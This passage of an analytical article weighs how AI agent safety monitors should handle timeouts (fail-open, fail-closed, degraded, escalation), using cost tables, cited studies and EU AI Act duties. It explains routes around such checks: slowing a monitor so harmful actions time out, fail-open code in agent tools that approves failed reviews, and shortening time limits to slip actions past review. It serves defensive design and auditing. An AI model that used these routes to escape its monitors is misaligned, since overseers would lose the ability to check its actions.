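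The next table uses that fallback and keeps p at 0.001. Asking a person costs €1, and the person refuses half of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Half is a generous estimate, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6%.

| Action | H | B | Fail-open | Fail-closed | Fail-degraded | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | €50 | €1 | €0.05 | €1.00 | €0.12 | €1.07 |
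| Edit code under version control | €200 | €1 | €0.20 | €1.00 | €0.18 | €1.15 |
| Email someone outside the company | €20,000 | €2 | €20.00 | €2.00 | €8.20 | €11.10 |
| Delete a database | €500,000 | €5 | €500.00 | €5.00 | €200.50 | €251.25 |

*File reads* should fail open on these figures. But the €50 estimate of harm from a read holds only if something else stops the agent from sending the contents out. If emails also fail open, an agent could read a confidential file and send it to a stranger in one slow minute, so the right policy for reads depends on the policy for emails.

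For *code edits*, fail-open and the fallback perform almost the same, and we can't tell from the invented figures which is better. Version control keeps the old code, so a developer can undo a bad edit, but only if nobody has run the new code first. If a company's software automatically publishes each edit within minutes, its edits should be treated like the emails.

*External emails* should fail closed or wait for a second review attempt, since most can wait a minute. Only a strict fallback could do better than refusal. One that refused half of all harmless emails would still have to miss fewer than 5% of the harmful ones.

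A *database deletion* should also fail closed. Asking a person would cost less than refusing only if that person caught more than 99% of harmful deletions.

Escalation makes more sense when a refusal is expensive. Suppose the deletion is part of a move to new servers that the company must finish tonight, so B is €500 instead of €5. Fail-open and fail-closed would each cost about €500 per timeout, and escalation about €276. The fallback would cost slightly less if it were as accurate as assumed, but a simple rule probably can't tell harmful deletions from harmless ones that well.

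Escalation also requires the action to wait for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports that in five toolkits for building agents, actions that needed approval could still run while the agent was paused or had timed out.

In some settings, refusal is dangerous. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a check for robots controlled by a language model. The check fails closed for ordinary work, but a separate policy can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. If the check refused these actions because a network was down, B could be as large as H.

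### The cost of one global setting

Suppose the 1,000 daily actions consist of 600 reads, 300 code edits, 95 emails and five deletions, all with the same 2% timeout rate.

| Setting | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|
| Fail-open for everything | €90 |
| Escalate everything | €66 |
| Fail-degraded for everything | €38 |
| Fail-closed for everything | €22 |
| The cheapest policy for each action | €6 |

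Under global fail-open, emails and deletions cause 98% of the cost, though they make up a tenth of the actions. Under global fail-closed, about 80% of the cost comes from refused reads and edits. A single setting works well only when an agent does one kind of work. If this agent could only read files and edit code, fail-open would cost under €2 a day and fail-closed about €18.

*Five Layers Between Your AI Agent and a Production Outage* (Potluri, 2026) describes a system for cloud servers that sorts actions this way. The system scores reads at 0.1, reversible changes such as a restart at 0.4, and potentially irreversible ones such as a deletion at 0.9. Low-risk actions skip most of the checks, while high-risk ones wait up to five minutes for a person to respond, and the system rejects them if no one does. The score depends on the kind of operation, so an "update" that overwrites something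 irreplaceable would get the score of a reversible change unless another check caught it.

### Why p may be higher than the overall rate of harm

A company that knows one action in a thousand is harmful can't assume that the same is true of timeouts. If harmful actions take longer to review, they make up a larger share of the timeouts:

p = overall rate of harm × timeout rate for harmful actions / overall timeout rate

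| Harmful actions that time out | p | Break-even H/B |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, the same as other actions | 0.1% | 999 |
| 20% | 1% | 99 |
| All of them | 5% | 19 |

An attacker who could slow the monitor might make it time out on every harmful action. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, points out that a small input can make a language model write an output many times longer than usual, so an attacker can control how much computing each request needs. In that case, fail-closed would do less damage than fail-open, even for the file reads.

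Evidence from ordinary use is mixed. Potluri ran 100 test prompts through the cloud system. Reads took 0.9 seconds on average, destructive operations 9.6 seconds and risky changes to live systems 13.9 seconds, so a two-second limit would probably time out mostly on dangerous actions. But Potluri also reports that blocked actions averaged only 0.35 seconds, because the first check could stop them before the slower ones began. These results are hard to reconcile because the system handled every destructive operation correctly, though the lower figure may cover only actions that the first check stopped.

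### Costs outside the formula

The formula treats each timeout as a separate event, but refusals can cause further timeouts. In the earlier queue example, 14% of requests missed the one-second limit even before the company cut the monitor's capacity. Suppose each agent repeats a timed-out request once. The repeats add load, which causes more timeouts and more repeats, and in this model the queue keeps growing until nearly every request times out. With a two-second limit, the same monitor would settle at about 2% timeouts. The model exaggerates the effect because it assumes that agents don't slow down while they wait, but a short limit combined with retries can overload a monitor that could otherwise handle its load.

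Several parts of an agent's software may also retry the same request. If the agent, the program that runs it and the network library each try three times, one action can produce 27 requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists two design rules that prevent this: one stated limit should cover total time and attempts, and no layer should retry what another has already retried.

Blocked users also add to the load. According to a post on tianpan.co, they rarely report the problem and instead rephrase, retry or leave. The post also says that companies usually give a monitor only a fraction of the main model's computing capacity, so the monitor overloads first when traffic rises.

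A refusal can also make later steps in a task fail. At a 2% timeout rate, a task with 20 reviewed actions has a 33% chance of at least one refusal. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a test of rule-based checks, reports an extreme example from a simulated medical system. The rules denied every attempt to register a patient in the harmless test cases, so most of the later steps failed because the patient didn't exist. Those denials were deliberate, but a timeout at the same step would have the same result. B should therefore include the work that depends on the refused action, which makes B larger for a refusal early in a task than for one at the end.

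Finally, users may switch off a check that refuses too much. As in the Codex example, fail-closed would lose its advantage here if just over 2% of users switched the check off.

### The published cases for each side

Bhavsar recommends failing open, with an alert, after 200 milliseconds so that users don't notice the check. He would apply fail-closed to safety-critical checks, such as removing personal data, and fail-open to minor ones, such as adjusting tone. Failing open is sensible for tone, but a 200-millisecond limit would cut off many monitors before they finished. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) cites review times of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds for different safety models. With the slowest models, nearly every action would run unchecked and set off an alert.

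*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a research monitor that uses fixed rules and fails open. If a rule crashes, the software records the error and lets the action run, so that a bug in the monitor doesn't block legitimate work. This is easier to defend than failing open when a model review is too slow, because simple fixed rules should rarely fail.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model, and argues for fail-closed. In Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, an optional check uses a model to judge whether a tool call follows the security policy. If the request fails or the model's reply is empty or unreadable, the check returns "allow". Two later safeguards would block the action if the check reported an error, but no error reaches them because the earlier code has already turned the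 failure into an approval. A timed-out request would presumably have the same effect.

The study found 146 cases of fail-open handling in 30 of the systems. This is good evidence that the problem is common, but weaker evidence that it causes harm. Only 23 of the cases were part of a route that an attacker could exploit or a model error could trigger, and failing closed alone would have narrowed one of those routes and blocked none. However, the tests covered only bad replies from the model, not attackers who make the model too slow to reply.

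Ferrando (2026) proves in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a monitor prevents all unsafe effects if four conditions hold: every action passes through it, it checks actions one at a time against what has actually happened, it rejects every unsafe action, and a failure blocks the action. Fail-open removes the last condition, so the proof does not apply. The proof also doesn't show that the guarantee is worth its drawbacks.

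Much of the disagreement is about whether an alert is useful. If staff can undo a share *a* of the harm after an alert, the expected harm from failing open falls from *pH* to *p*(1 − *a*)*H*, plus the work of handling the alert. The share *a* may be close to 1 for a code edit but is close to 0 for an email.

The two sides also differ on why monitors fail. A crash caused by a random bug doesn't make the action more likely to be harmful, but an attacker who causes the failure can raise p enough that even low-stakes actions should fail closed. The case for fail-open also depends on refusals being very disruptive or on another safeguard catching the harm. Gemini CLI had later safeguards, but they couldn't work.

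### Who controls the time limit

Suppose a company's security team relies on a fail-open monitor to keep customer data out of external emails. The product team controls the agent's settings, and another team runs the monitor's servers.

If the product team cuts the limit from two seconds to one, coverage in the earlier lognormal example falls from 94% to 65%. If the server team cuts capacity by 30% to save money, coverage in the queue example falls from 86% to 39%. Neither change affects the monitor's rules, model, or fail-open setting, so the security team may not notice.

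Neither team needs to intend harm, but an employee who wanted to get one email past the monitor could also lower the limit for a few minutes and then restore it.

Under fail-closed, a one-second limit would make the agent refuse 35% of emails, and the product team would soon notice. Under fail-open, the consequences of a short limit fall on people who had no part in setting it.

One agent can also use up the review capacity that protects another. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an experimental operating system that reviews each tool call with a language model. The model handles one request at a time and takes about 0.36 seconds for each, so the system can review about 2.8 calls a second. An untrusted agent that sends many requests can delay reviews of a highly trusted agent's calls. If three agents each sent a request at once, the third would wait about 1.07 seconds, just over Copilot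 Studio's limit. Son's system denies all tool calls if the model is unavailable, so an overloaded model can stop every agent but can't let their actions through unchecked.

The security team could protect itself by treating the time limit as part of the security policy and requiring its own approval for any change. In Ferrando's software, the time limit is part of each monitor's configuration, next to the rules for what the monitor sees. The team could also ask for minimum coverage, such as a verdict on 99% of external emails before they go out. A cut to either the time limit or the server capacity would then show up as a missed target.

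### Records that would expose a weakened check

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Coverage for each type of action | Gaps that the overall figure hides |
| Every action that ran without a verdict | What staff still need to review |
| Late block verdicts | Harm that the monitor recognised too late |
| Every change to the limit, with its time and author | Who shortened the limit, and for how long |

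If all five of the workload's daily deletions timed out, overall coverage would fall by only half a percentage point.

Late block verdicts let a company estimate p. The workload produces 600 timeouts in 30 days. If the monitor finishes those reviews, and staff confirm that six of the actions it would have blocked were harmful, p is at least 1% and the break-even is at most 99. Copilot kills a command hook at the time limit, so there are no late verdicts, but a company could get the same information by rerunning the timed-out actions through the monitor later without a limit.

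The change log should also cover the monitor's capacity and the timeout policy, since changing either can weaken the check even if the limit stays the same.

Penserai's *LLM guardrails* documents an open-source tool that fails closed by default and counts errors separately under each policy. An operator who switches it to fail-open can therefore see how often actions run without a verdict.

A falling block rate is a less reliable warning. Potluri's system raises an alarm if it blocks fewer than 70% of actions in any five minutes. That threshold might suit a test in which 60 of the 100 prompts were dangerous, but only one action in a thousand is harmful in this workload, so the alarm would sound constantly.

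### What the EU AI Act and logging standards require

The EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require any of these records, though one of its general duties may cover some of them for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I. An ordinary coding or email agent probably falls outside both groups.

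Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help monitor how it operates. Such situations plausibly include late blocks and actions that ran without their safety check. But Article 12 doesn't mention timeouts, missing verdicts or changes to settings. Its only detailed list of required log entries, which includes the start and end time of each use, applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance.

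Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and can override or stop it. It sets no time limit and no minimum coverage. Because it concerns human oversight, it applies more directly to escalation than to an automated monitor. A provider would find it hard to justify treating an unanswered request for human approval as permission.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness. This might support a fail-degraded or fail-closed policy, but the article doesn't require either.

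All three articles apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures.

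Those standards could eventually be more specific. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) identifies two that relate to Article 12. In June 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on ISO/IEC 24970 by the German standards body DIN, describes the standard's scope as requirements for logging events in AI systems, but doesn't specify whether a missing verdict counts as an event.

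*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from how people delegate tasks and exercise oversight. On that reading, a log should show both whether a check was switched on and whether it decided the action. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, so a company that wants such records from a vendor should require them in the contract.
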